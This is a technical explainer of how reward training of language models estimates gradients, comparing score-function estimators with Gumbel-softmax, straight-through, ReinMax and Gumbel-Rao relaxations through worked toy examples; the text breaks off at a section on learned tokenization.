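# Why language models are trained on rewards with score-function gradients rather than by backpropagation through the reward model

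## How a reward reaches a language model, and where the gradient stops

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it to predict text that people have written. Most then train it further on a reward, a numerical score for text the model has produced. A program can compute the reward, for instance by checking the answer to a sum. Where no program can judge the text, developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to score it, usually using people's comparisons of pairs of texts.

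The standard methods for training a language model on rewards sample texts from it, score them with a reward model, and make the texts that scored well more probable. This is cruder than backpropagating from the reward into the language model's weights. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train nearly all neural networks, works backwards from a network's output to compute how fast that output would change with each weight. The reward model is a neural network that takes the language model's output as its input, but the gradient stops between the two networks, where tokens are sampled.

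### From logits to a scored text

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, uses a vocabulary of 32,000. The network replaces each token of the text so far with a list of numbers, called its embedding. After many layers of arithmetic, it outputs 32,000 numbers called logits, one for each token that could come next. A function called softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops at an end marker or a length limit.

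The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Such products are tiny. For nine tokens at 1/32,000 each, Patel gets 2.84 × 10⁻⁴¹, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the text of $T$ tokens that follows it, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The language model $\pi_\theta$, usually called the policy in reward training, is a probability distribution over texts given a prompt.

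Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built their reward model out of the language model itself. They added a linear layer to the final embedding of a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, so that the network output a single number for a prompt and its continuation. Human labelers picked the best of four continuations of a prompt, and training raised the score of the chosen one relative to the other three. The resulting score, $r(x,y)$, stands in for a human judgment on which people differ. When the researchers labeled continuations themselves, they picked the same one about 60% of the time on two of the tasks, compared with 25% by chance.

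Training does not maximise this score alone. Ziegler and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\rho$, and charged the policy for moving away from it:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\rho), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\rho) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Both averages run over prompts from a data set and texts that the policy produces. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty keeps the policy's texts varied and within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. For a single text, the two terms combine into one number, $R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\rho(y\mid x))$.

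### The step without a derivative

The policy's logits and probabilities change smoothly as its weights change. The reward model first looks up an embedding for each token, and every step after that is differentiable, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of the reward with respect to each token's embedding. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses these gradients in a method that inserts tokens into a text during generation to raise its reward. However, the gradients are not always reliable. Sampling tokens directly from them made the method unstable, and the paper attributes this to token-level gradients that were noisy or semantically inconsistent.

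The policy and the reward model are both differentiable, but the token that passes between them is an integer. The policy outputs probabilities, sampling picks a token, say number 4,512, and the reward model looks up row 4,512 of its embedding table. Token 4,513 may be an unrelated word, and there is no token 4,512.3, so the reward has no gradient with respect to the token number.

Sampling a token can be written as a function of the weights and a random number $u$ between 0 and 1. The interval from 0 to 1 is divided into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and the sampled token is the one whose segment contains $u$. If $u$ is held fixed and the weights change slightly, the borders between segments shift a little, but $u$ almost always stays in the same segment, so the token stays the same. The token is therefore a step function of the weights, and its derivative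 is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along the chain, so a zero here makes the product zero, whatever the reward model's derivative is.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) describes the path from a parameter to a cost as "blocked" by the sampled variable between them. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) adopts the convention that the gradient of any sampling operation is zero. A text of $T$ tokens contains $T$ sampled variables, each of which blocks the gradient.

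The expected reward is nevertheless a smooth function of the model's weights. It is the sum, over all possible texts, of each text's reward times its probability, and the probabilities vary smoothly with the weights. Nobody can compute this sum, because there are too many possible texts. In one of their tasks, Ziegler and colleagues had the policy write 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows roughly 10¹¹³ different texts. Any usable method therefore has to estimate the gradient from a small number of samples.

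### The score-function gradient

The estimate that language-model training relies on takes three lines. Fix a prompt, leave it out of the notation, and treat $R(y)$ for the moment as a plain number attached to each text:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J &= \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y) = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)\\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\\
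&= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line moves the derivative inside the sum. The second uses the rule for the derivative of a logarithm, $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. The third expresses the sum as an average over texts that the policy produces, which we can estimate by sampling. We draw a text, score it, compute the gradient of its log-probability by backpropagation through the policy alone, and multiply that gradient by the score.

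The score-function gradient takes its name from statistics, where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is called the score. This is unrelated to the score a reward model outputs. In reinforcement learning, the same estimator is called REINFORCE, the name Ronald Williams gave it in 1992, but *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces it to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was working on the design of stable nuclear reactors. Modern descendants such as PPO and GRPO keep its core. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the whole family from the expected reward using the score-function identity.

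The score-function gradient contains no derivative of $R$, so the reward may come from a neural network, a unit test or a person. Verifiable rewards, which a program computes, have no derivative, so backpropagating through them would be impossible even if tokens were not discrete.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but single estimates can lie far from the average. The cheapest remedy is a baseline, a number $b$ to subtract from the reward. It introduces no bias because the score itself averages to zero:

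$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are, so their changes sum to zero. $R$ also depends on the weights, because it includes the KL penalty, which contains $\pi_\theta$. Differentiating $R$ would add the term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)]$ to the gradient, but this term is zero by the same identity.

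Schulman and colleagues recommend the expected reward as a baseline, which generally lowers the variance a good deal. GRPO estimates it as the mean reward of a group of texts drawn for the same prompt (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *VL Norm*). Strictly, the baseline $b$ must not depend on the text whose reward it corrects, but a group mean includes that text's reward. This does little harm, because subtracting the mean of all $G$ rewards gives exactly $(1 - 1/G)$ times the result of subtracting the mean of the others, so the average gradient shrinks but keeps its direction. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is a separate change.) Some methods avoid this shrinkage by leaving the text's own reward out of the mean.

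### The pathwise gradient and the case in which it works

Suppose the policy chose an amount, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. A common design has the network output a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and draws the action from a Gaussian with these values. One can write the draw as

$$x = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

All the randomness now sits in $\varepsilon$, which has nothing to do with the weights. For a given $\varepsilon$ the action is an ordinary differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Raise $\mu$ by a hundredth and $x$ rises by a hundredth. If the reward $f(x)$ is differentiable too, the chain rule runs unbroken from reward to weights:

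$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[f'(x)\,\nabla_\theta x\big]$$

This is the pathwise gradient, also known as the reparameterization trick.

A small example shows how much less the pathwise estimate varies. Let the reward be $-(x-3)^2$, so the best action is 3, and let $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. The true gradient with respect to $\mu$ is 6. A single pathwise estimate is $6 - 2\varepsilon$, which has variance 4. A single score-function estimate is $-(\varepsilon-3)^2\varepsilon$, which also averages 6 but has variance 222. Subtracting the expected reward of −10 as a baseline reduces that variance to 82. Even with the baseline, the score-function estimator needs about twenty draws to match the variance of a single pathwise draw.

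The pathwise estimate's advantage in variance depends on the reward not changing too steeply. Mohamed and colleagues report a bound on the pathwise variance that depends on the reward's steepest slope and does not grow with the number of dimensions. They also plot rewards that oscillate or peak sharply, for which the pathwise estimate can have higher variance than the score-function estimate. A reward model is a large network that may have steep slopes, so finding a way to pass gradients through discrete tokens would not by itself ensure a low-variance gradient.

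### Two tokens

The smallest language model has one weight, $\theta$, and writes one token. It writes token A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and token B otherwise. Token A gets a reward of 1 and token B gets 0, with no KL penalty, so the expected reward is $p$. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. At $\theta = 0$, $p$ is 0.5 and the derivative is 0.25.

The score is $1-p = 0.5$ when the draw gives A and $-p = -0.5$ when it gives B. The single-sample estimates are as follows.

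| Token drawn | Reward | Score | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 × (−0.5) = 0 | (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 |

Without a baseline, the gradient estimate is correct on average, but the estimate from any single draw is wrong. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward makes every estimate correct, because drawing the bad token now gives the same estimate as drawing the good one.

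The expected reward removes all the noise in that example only because $p = 0.5$, where it equals the ideal baseline, $1-p$. At $p = 0.9$, the true gradient is 0.09, and using the expected reward of 0.9 as the baseline gives estimates of 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B. They still average 0.09, but their standard deviation is 0.24, compared with 0.03 without a baseline. A baseline of 0.1 would remove the noise. With three or more tokens of differing rewards, no single number removes it entirely. A fixed baseline never biases the estimate, and it usually, but not always, reduces the noise.

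The pathwise gradient fails differently. At $\theta = 0$, we can draw the token using a random point $u$, choosing A if $u < p$ and B otherwise. If $u = 0.3$, the token is A and stays A after a small change in $\theta$, so the derivative of the reward is 0. If $u = 0.8$, the token stays B and the derivative is again 0. The same is true for every $u$ except exactly 0.5, which has probability 0. Averaging a million of these estimates therefore gives 0, but the correct gradient is 0.25.

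The missing gradient of 0.25 comes from draws near the boundary between the two tokens. Raising $\theta$ by 0.01 raises $p$ to about 0.5025, so draws between 0.5 and 0.5025 change from B to A, and each gains one point of reward. These are about 0.25% of all draws, so the average reward rises by about 0.0025. Dividing that by 0.01 gives 0.25. The weight affects the reward only through these rare switches between tokens, and a derivative taken at a single draw misses them.

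### One number for a whole text

In a real model the difference in information per sample is very large. For each of Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token texts, a score-function update gets one number from the reward model. The gradient of the log-probability has as many entries as the policy has weights, but the policy and the sampled text fix its direction, and the reward determines only the size and sign of the step along it. At the level of logits, a reward above the baseline raises the sampled token's logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Whether one of those other tokens would have been better remains unknown until a later sample includes it.

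One backward pass through a reward model of the same width, with embeddings of 1,280 numbers, yields 1,280 slopes for each of the 24 tokens, or 30,720 in total. To estimate how replacing one token with another would change the reward, one takes the dot product of the slopes at that position and the difference between the two tokens' embeddings. This gives estimates for about 1.2 million single-token swaps. They assume that the reward changes linearly between embeddings, which is a strong assumption because embeddings lie far apart. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* reports noisy gradients, which is consistent with the estimates being rough. Even so, a rough direction for every token provides much more information than a single reward for the whole response.

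Using a single reward for the whole text also makes the gradient estimate noisier as texts get longer. REINFORCE multiplies the log-probability of every token by the return of the whole text, and Shen and colleagues identify this uniform credit as a source of its high variance. Suppose the two-token model writes $T$ tokens, each A or B with the same weight $\theta = 0$, and only the first token determines the reward, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The true gradient is still 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, the first token contributes exactly 0.25. Each later token contributes plus or minus 0.25 at random, because it is credited with a reward it did not influence. These later contributions average zero, but their variance adds up to $(T-1)/16$. At 101 tokens the standard deviation is 2.5, ten times the gradient, and it takes an average over 100 sampled texts to reduce it to the size of the gradient.

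Schulman et al. state that the variance of the score-function gradient often grows linearly with the dimension of what is sampled. To look for this pattern in a language model, He et al. drew 128 answers to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. They computed each answer's gradient for part of the model's last layer and measured its distance from the mean gradient. The squared distance rose in proportion to the length of the answer. Their derivation of this relationship ignores correlations between tokens, so the measurement is stronger evidence than the derivation.

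This noise slows training. He and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, giving long answers less weight in the update. The model took 375 steps to match the accuracy that an established recipe, DAPO, reached at step 1,000. Answers in this kind of training range from a few dozen tokens to several thousand. A pathwise gradient would avoid this particular problem. As Mohamed and colleagues point out, differentiating through the reward includes only the paths by which a parameter affects the reward, so the later tokens in the toy example would contribute nothing.

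Part of the block can sometimes be avoided. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to grade other models' answers by writing out their reasoning and then giving a one-digit grade. The reasoning consists of sampled tokens, so it gets a score-function gradient. For the grade, they averaged the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the model's probabilities, instead of sampling a token, and penalised the average's squared distance from the correct grade. Ten digits are few enough to sum over, and the average is smooth in the model's weights, so the error passes back by ordinary backpropagation.

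There are too many texts, 10¹¹³, to sum over. One can either replace the token with something continuous, as Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through estimator do, or give up the reward model's derivative and use only its output, one number per text. Almost all reward training of language models has taken the second approach, but the arithmetic above does not show whether this was necessary. Discrete tokens may impose a hard limit, so that every continuous replacement fails on texts of useful length. They may pose only a practical difficulty, which the second approach overcomes with more samples and the first might overcome with better approximations. Or blocking the gradient may be a benefit, if a policy that could use the derivative of an imperfect reward model would more quickly find ways to raise its reward that make the text worse.

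## Relaxed sampling and its errors over long sequences

A relaxation replaces the sampled token with a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the mixture weights change smoothly with the policy's logits. The reward model then reads a weighted average of token embeddings, called a soft token, so backpropagation can run from the reward to the policy's parameters. However, real text contains no soft tokens, which causes much of the trouble with relaxations. Two groups independently introduced the standard relaxation. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) named it Gumbel-Softmax, the name used here, in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) named it the Concrete distribution in *The Concrete Distribution*.

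### From Gumbel noise to soft tokens

The method starts from the Gumbel-max trick, which picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. For each token $i$, with logit $\ell_i$, the trick draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, computes the Gumbel noise $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and adds the noise to the logit. It then picks the token with the largest total.

We can see why by treating $-\log u_i$ as the random time until an alarm clock rings, which is 1 on average. Dividing this time by $e^{\ell_i}$ gives the ringing time of a clock that runs at rate $e^{\ell_i}$, and the token with the largest total is the one whose clock rings first. The chance that clock $i$ rings first is its share of the total rate, $e^{\ell_i}/\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$, which is the softmax.

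All the randomness now sits in the noise, as it did in the steering-wheel example, but picking the largest total is still a step function of the logits. The Gumbel-softmax replaces the pick with a softmax at a temperature $\tau$:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((\ell_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ell_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to one, and the soft token is the weighted average of the token embeddings. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the winning token's weight approaches 1 and the soft token approaches that token's embedding.

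Maddison and colleagues illustrate the distribution with three states whose probabilities are in the ratio 2 : 0.5 : 1. Call them tokens A, B and C. Their probabilities are 0.571, 0.143 and 0.286, and their logits are 0.69, −0.69 and 0. Suppose the random numbers are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70, which give noise of −0.19, 0.67 and 1.03. Adding the noise to the logits gives totals of 0.51, −0.02 and 1.03, so C is sampled because its total is largest. The table gives the weights for this draw and for a second draw in which A's random number is 0.47, which makes A's total almost equal to C's. The last column is the slope of C's weight with respect to C's logit, $w_C(1-w_C)/\tau$.

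| Draw | Temperature | Weights of A, B, C | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| C wins clearly | 1 | 0.305, 0.180, 0.515 | 0.250 |
| C wins clearly | 0.1 | 0.005, 0.000, 0.995 | 0.053 |
| C barely beats A | 1 | 0.412, 0.152, 0.436 | 0.246 |
| C barely beats A | 0.1 | 0.362, 0.000, 0.638 | 2.31 |

At temperature 1 the slope is almost the same in both draws, but the soft token is a blend that resembles no real token. At temperature 0.1 the soft token usually resembles a real one, but the slope varies by a factor of more than 40. The gradient estimate is noisy at low temperature because nearly all of the gradient comes from near-ties, which are rare.

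We can calculate both errors in the two-token model. At $\theta = 0$ the true gradient is 0.25. Suppose the reward model's score for a soft token is the weight of token A. At temperature 1, the Gumbel-softmax gradient averages 0.167 over the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.07. This average gradient is too small because raising $\theta$ increases the average weight of A by less than it increases the probability of A. At temperature 0.1, the average gradient is 0.248, close to the true gradient, but the standard deviation is 0.59.

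*Improved Gradient-Based Optimization Over Discrete Distributions* (2018) gives exact formulas for a simpler relaxation of two tokens, in which the soft weight climbs from 0 to 1 along a straight ramp of slope $\alpha$. The slope plays the part of one over the temperature. A random draw lands on the ramp with probability $1/\alpha$ and has derivative $\alpha$ there and 0 elsewhere, so the derivative averages 1 and has variance $\alpha - 1$. The relaxation misstates the expected reward by

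$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\int_0^1 f(x)\,dx - \frac{f(0)+f(1)}{2}\right]$$

where $f(x)$ is the reward for a soft token with weight $x$ on token A. A steeper ramp shrinks this error in the same proportion as it raises the variance. The integral covers mixtures that never occur in text.

Jang and colleagues started training at a high temperature and lowered it to a small value above zero. Maddison and colleagues kept the temperature fixed and did not find that lowering it mattered in their experiments.

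### Straight-through gradients and the reward between tokens

An older method, the straight-through estimator, keeps real tokens in the forward pass and approximates only in the backward pass. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) described it in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* for neurons that output 0 or 1 and switch parts of a larger network on and off. It takes the gradient with respect to the neuron's output and uses it unchanged as the gradient with respect to the neuron's input. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that later authors have used the same name for a second, more principled estimator, which approximates the difference between the two outputs by a straight line.

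For tokens, the usual version has two steps. The program samples a token $D$, written as a list of zeros with a 1 in the token's place, and the reward model scores it as it would any real token. The backward pass then multiplies the reward's slope at $D$ by the derivative of the policy's probabilities $\pi$:

$$\hat g = \frac{\partial f(D)}{\partial D}\cdot\frac{d\pi}{d\theta}$$

Jang and colleagues also proposed a straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which uses the derivative of the soft token $w$ in place of that of $\pi$.

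The two-token model shows where the bias comes from. Let $f(x)$ again be the reward when token A has weight $x$, with $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$. In real text, $x$ is always 0 or 1, so the expected reward is still $p$ and the true gradient at $\theta = 0$ is still 0.25, regardless of the values of $f$ between 0 and 1. The straight-through estimate is $0.25 f'(1)$ when token A is drawn and $0.25 f'(0)$ when token B is drawn, so its average is $0.25 \times [f'(0)+f'(1)]/2$.

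| Reward $f(x)$ | Slope at B, $f'(0)$ | Slope at A, $f'(1)$ | Average straight-through gradient | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $x^3$ | 0 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| $x - \sin(2\pi x)/\pi$ | −1 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The wavy function in the last row dips just after 0, climbs steeply through the middle, and falls back to 1 at the end. Its slope is negative at both real tokens, so every draw gives an estimate of −0.25. Training would make the worse token increasingly probable. Drawing more samples would not help, because the estimate has no noise to average away.

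Reward models are trained on human comparisons of real texts, which provide information about $f(0)$ and $f(1)$ but not directly about the values in between, and the slope at a token depends on those values. *A Fourier View of REINFORCE* (2018) describes the straight-through estimator as using a network's local derivative in place of the difference between two discrete values. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) describes the bias as especially serious when the objective is defined only on discrete outputs. A reward model is a borderline case because it will return a score for a soft token, but nobody has checked what that score should be.

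The wavy function is contrived, and real reward models may be much closer to linear between tokens. But in general, even the sign of the straight-through gradient is not guaranteed to be right. Bengio and colleagues note that it is right for a single layer of neurons but need not be once the gradient passes through more layers, and a reward model has dozens of layers.

The plain Gumbel-softmax is more accurate on the wavy function because it passes mixtures to the reward model and so samples the slope across the whole interval. At temperature 1, its average gradients for the three functions are 0.167, 0.150 and 0.268. At temperature 0.1, they are all close to 0.25, because the slopes between 0 and 1 must add up to $f(1) - f(0)$ however the function bends. The straight-through Gumbel-softmax does not have this advantage, because it takes slopes only at real tokens. As its temperature approaches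 0, its averages approach 0.375 for the cubic and −0.25 for the wavy function.

### ReinMax and Gumbel-Rao

Researchers have improved the straight-through estimator in two ways, by using the slopes at the tokens better and by averaging out some of the noise. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, began by writing the exact gradient as a sum over pairs of tokens:

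$$\nabla = \sum_i \sum_j \pi_j\,\big[f(I_i) - f(I_j)\big]\,\frac{d\pi_i}{d\theta}$$

Here $I_i$ is the list with a 1 in the place of token $i$. They proved that the average of the straight-through estimator is this formula with each difference $f(I_i)-f(I_j)$ replaced by the slope at $I_j$ times the step from $I_j$ to $I_i$. Their own estimator, ReinMax, uses the average of the slopes at the two ends of the step. Wang and Bui (2026) interpret this geometrically in *Beyond ReinMax*. The difference in reward is the area under the slope curve between two tokens, which the straight-through estimator approximates with a rectangle and ReinMax with a trapezoid.

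The two-token model with $p = 0.9$, where the true gradient is 0.09, shows the improvement. For $f(x) = x^2$, the straight-through average is 0.162 and the ReinMax average is exactly 0.09, because the slope of $f$ is linear and the trapezoid rule is exact for linear functions. For $x^3$, the straight-through average is 0.243 and the ReinMax average is 0.135. For the wavy function, both averages are −0.09 because both methods use only the slopes at the ends.

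ReinMax needs only one forward and one backward pass, like the straight-through estimator. Each draw gives the slope at only one token, so ReinMax weights the draws to make the average come out right, which makes it noisier. With $p = 0.9$ and $f(x) = x$, the straight-through estimate is 0.09 on every draw, but ReinMax gives 0.05 when the token is A and 0.45 when it is B. Wang and Bui measured standard deviations of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through in a small image model. They also tried unequal weights for the two slopes, but equal weights worked best. Simpson's rule is more accurate but would need the slope halfway between two tokens, and they object that $f$ should in principle receive only real tokens.

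*Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (Paulus, Maddison and Krause, 2020) introduced the noise-averaging approach. Many different values of the Gumbel noise lead to the same token. The Gumbel-Rao estimator samples a token, draws several sets of noise that would have produced it, and averages the soft token's derivative over them. In theory this lowers the variance without changing the mean, and the reward model runs only once because every set of noise gives the same token. Paulus and colleagues describe the gains as sometimes modest but persistent, and largest at low temperatures or with small batches.

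Liu and colleagues compared these methods on two tasks. In ListOps, a network learns to parse nested lists of operations without seeing the correct parses. In the second, a variational autoencoder compresses images of handwritten digits. An encoder network turns each image into a short code of discrete symbols, and a decoder network reconstructs the image from the code. The autoencoder's loss is measured in nats, a unit of information, and lower is better.

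| Estimator | ListOps test accuracy | Loss, 24 symbols of 4 values | Loss, 8 symbols of 64 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 66.3 ± 0.5% | 112.0 | 113.9 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 67.3 ± 2.5% | 101.3 | 104.0 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 66.5 ± 0.9% | 100.0 | 112.3 |
| ReinMax | 68.1 ± 1.2% | 99.8 | 100.7 |

The ListOps differences are within the spread between runs. On the digits, ReinMax is clearly better than plain straight-through. Gumbel-Rao helps when each symbol has 4 values and hurts when it has 64, and Wang and Bui found the same pattern in their own runs. They also note that the public implementations of Gumbel-Rao omit a derivative in the published formula. These results may therefore not reflect the published estimator, and the guarantee of an unchanged mean does not cover those implementations.

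Averaging over noise also uses more memory. On a toy problem with 128 binary variables, Liu and colleagues measured 3 GB for Gumbel-Rao with 1,000 noise draws, compared with 5 MB for straight-through.

Wang and Bui's own variants of ReinMax accept more bias in exchange for less noise. On codes of eight 64-valued symbols, the less noisy of the two reached a training loss of 100.2, against 101.1 for ReinMax. They conclude that low noise matters more as the problem grows and low bias matters more when it is small. (REBAR and RELAX instead use a relaxation to reduce the noise of the score-function gradient without biasing it.)

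Liu and colleagues found that the Gumbel-based estimators did best at temperatures of 1 or below, while ReinMax and plain straight-through did best at 1 or above. Their explanation is that temperature controls the bias of a Gumbel-based estimator, but in the other two it only smooths the gradient, which makes it somewhat less accurate.

On short codes like these, relaxations often beat the score-function gradient. Jang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 20 ten-valued symbols and got a test loss of 101.5 with the Gumbel-softmax and 110.6 with the score function. Maddison and colleagues compared their relaxation with stronger score-function methods, with mixed results. On handwritten letters with a non-linear decoder, the relaxation scored 108.4 and the score-function method 116.4, where lower is better. On digits with a two-layer linear model, the relaxation scored 102.1 and the score-function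 method 92.9. Liu and colleagues report that ReinMax scored 107.5 on the letters, compared with 115.0 for RODEO, a score-function method with elaborate noise reduction, but that score-function methods do better on simpler problems with larger batches. They attribute ReinMax's better results to the extra information it receives, since it gets a vector of slopes where the score function gets one number.

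That argument applies even more strongly to text, but the experiments differ from reward training in ways that favour relaxations. The longest codes of many-valued symbols in Liu and colleagues' experiments had 32 symbols with 64 possible values each, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. An autoencoder's decoder also trains alongside the encoder and can adapt to soft inputs, but a reward model is normally frozen before the policy trains against it. These autoencoders draw all the symbols of a code at once, so no symbol becomes the input for the next.

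### Soft tokens fed back into the policy

The errors described so far affect each token separately. If each token were fed only to the reward model, a text of 1,000 tokens would contain more of these errors than a text of 10, but the error in the gradient would be no larger relative to the gradient itself. In a language model, each token is also part of the policy's input for later tokens, so an early token affects the reward both directly, through the reward model's input, and indirectly, by changing what the policy generates next.

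To capture the indirect effects, a relaxation has to feed each soft token back into the policy. Write $e_t$ for the soft token at position $t$. Its derivative with respect to the weights is

$$\frac{d e_t}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial e_t}{\partial \theta} + \sum_{s<t} \frac{\partial e_t}{\partial e_s}\,\frac{d e_s}{d\theta}$$

Each $\partial e_t/\partial e_s$ is a Jacobian, a table of slopes that gives the effect of each number in soft token $s$ on each number in soft token $t$. Token 1 can affect token 101 directly, since the policy reads the whole text so far, and also through every chain of tokens in between. Expanding the formula gives a product of Jacobians for each chain, and the longest chain has 100 of them. If each Jacobian stretches a change by 10%, their product multiplies it by about 13,800, and if each shrinks it by 10%, the product multiplies it by about 0.00003. Every Jacobian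 also contains the softmax slope, which is proportional to $1/\tau$, so lowering the temperature to make soft tokens more realistic makes the products more erratic.

The true gradient cannot explode in this way. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, changing one token, with all its effects on later tokens, changes the expected reward by at most 1. The derivative with respect to any one logit at one position is therefore at most 0.25 in magnitude. A chain of slopes has no such limit, and any excess over 0.25 is error. GRADE, a method for backpropagating a reward into a text model, provides some evidence of how large these gradients get in an actual language model.

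The bias in straight-through gradients also compounds along the chain. Suppose the slope at each sampled token overstates the effect on the next token by 50%, as the slopes of $x^3$ do in the two-token model. After ten steps, the estimate is too large by a factor of 58. If the slopes have the wrong sign, the sign of the estimate alternates between right and wrong with each added step. The score-function gradient also gets noisier as the chain gets longer, but drawing more samples reduces that noise, while it doesn't reduce the straight-through bias.

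The compounding stops if the policy continues from real tokens and no derivative passes through them. Each position then keeps only its direct effect on the reward. The gradient stays moderate at any length, but it ignores each token's influence on the rest of the text, so an opening phrase that leads the policy to a correct answer gets no credit for the answer.

The Gumbel-softmax also trains the policy on soft tokens, although the policy must later write real ones. In the two-token model at $\theta = 0$ and temperature 0.1, about 11% of draws give neither token a weight above 0.9. A text of 100 such tokens contains 11 clearly mixed ones on average, and only about one text in 100,000 contains none. Language models are often nearly certain of the next token, so a smaller share of their tokens would be mixed, but the number still grows with length. Each mixed token also becomes context for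 later tokens, so the policy learns to continue from inputs it will never receive in use. Straight-through methods avoid this mismatch because their forward pass uses real tokens.

Training can make the mismatch worse. One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most 15 bits of information, while a soft token can carry much more in the exact values of its weights. Maddison and colleagues warn that a network may learn to use this extra capacity, which disappears when real tokens replace the soft ones. They observed this in an image-completion task, where high temperatures produced intermediate values and a gap between the relaxed model and its discrete version. They conservatively suggest a temperature of at most $1/(n-1)$ for $n$ possible values. For 32,000 tokens that is about 0.00003, and at an exact tie between two tokens the slope would be about 8,000.

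Memory is a smaller obstacle. To backpropagate through generation, the program has to store the intermediate results of the reward model and of every step of the policy, then work backwards one step at a time. Each soft token is a list of 32,000 weights rather than a single integer, so 1,000 soft tokens take up 64 MB at two bytes per weight. Score-function training generates the text without storing intermediate results, then computes the log-probabilities of all the tokens in one parallel pass, which also needs memory in proportion to the length. The relaxation needs more memory at every length and is much harder to run in parallel, but its memory use need not grow any faster with length.

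Straight-through gradients can work over long sequences. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies them to simulations in which each step samples one of several possible reactions, which changes the state for the next step. The forward pass uses the sampled reaction and the backward pass uses a Gumbel-softmax. The paper reports that optimization was effective across its applications despite the bias. One possible reason is that a mixture of two reactions can be interpreted as a bit of each change to the state, whereas a mixture of two words has no natural meaning.

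### Learned token boundaries in long text

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of gradient on long text comes from models that learn where tokens begin and end. Most language models receive text that a fixed algorithm, usually byte-pair encoding, has already cut into tokens. Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026), in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of 147 million parameters that read raw bytes and sample a yes-or-no decision at each byte about whether to place a boundary. A penalty keeps the average near one boundary per five bytes. The reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to the bytes that follow. The texts were web pages cut to 4,096 bytes, or about 800 tokens.

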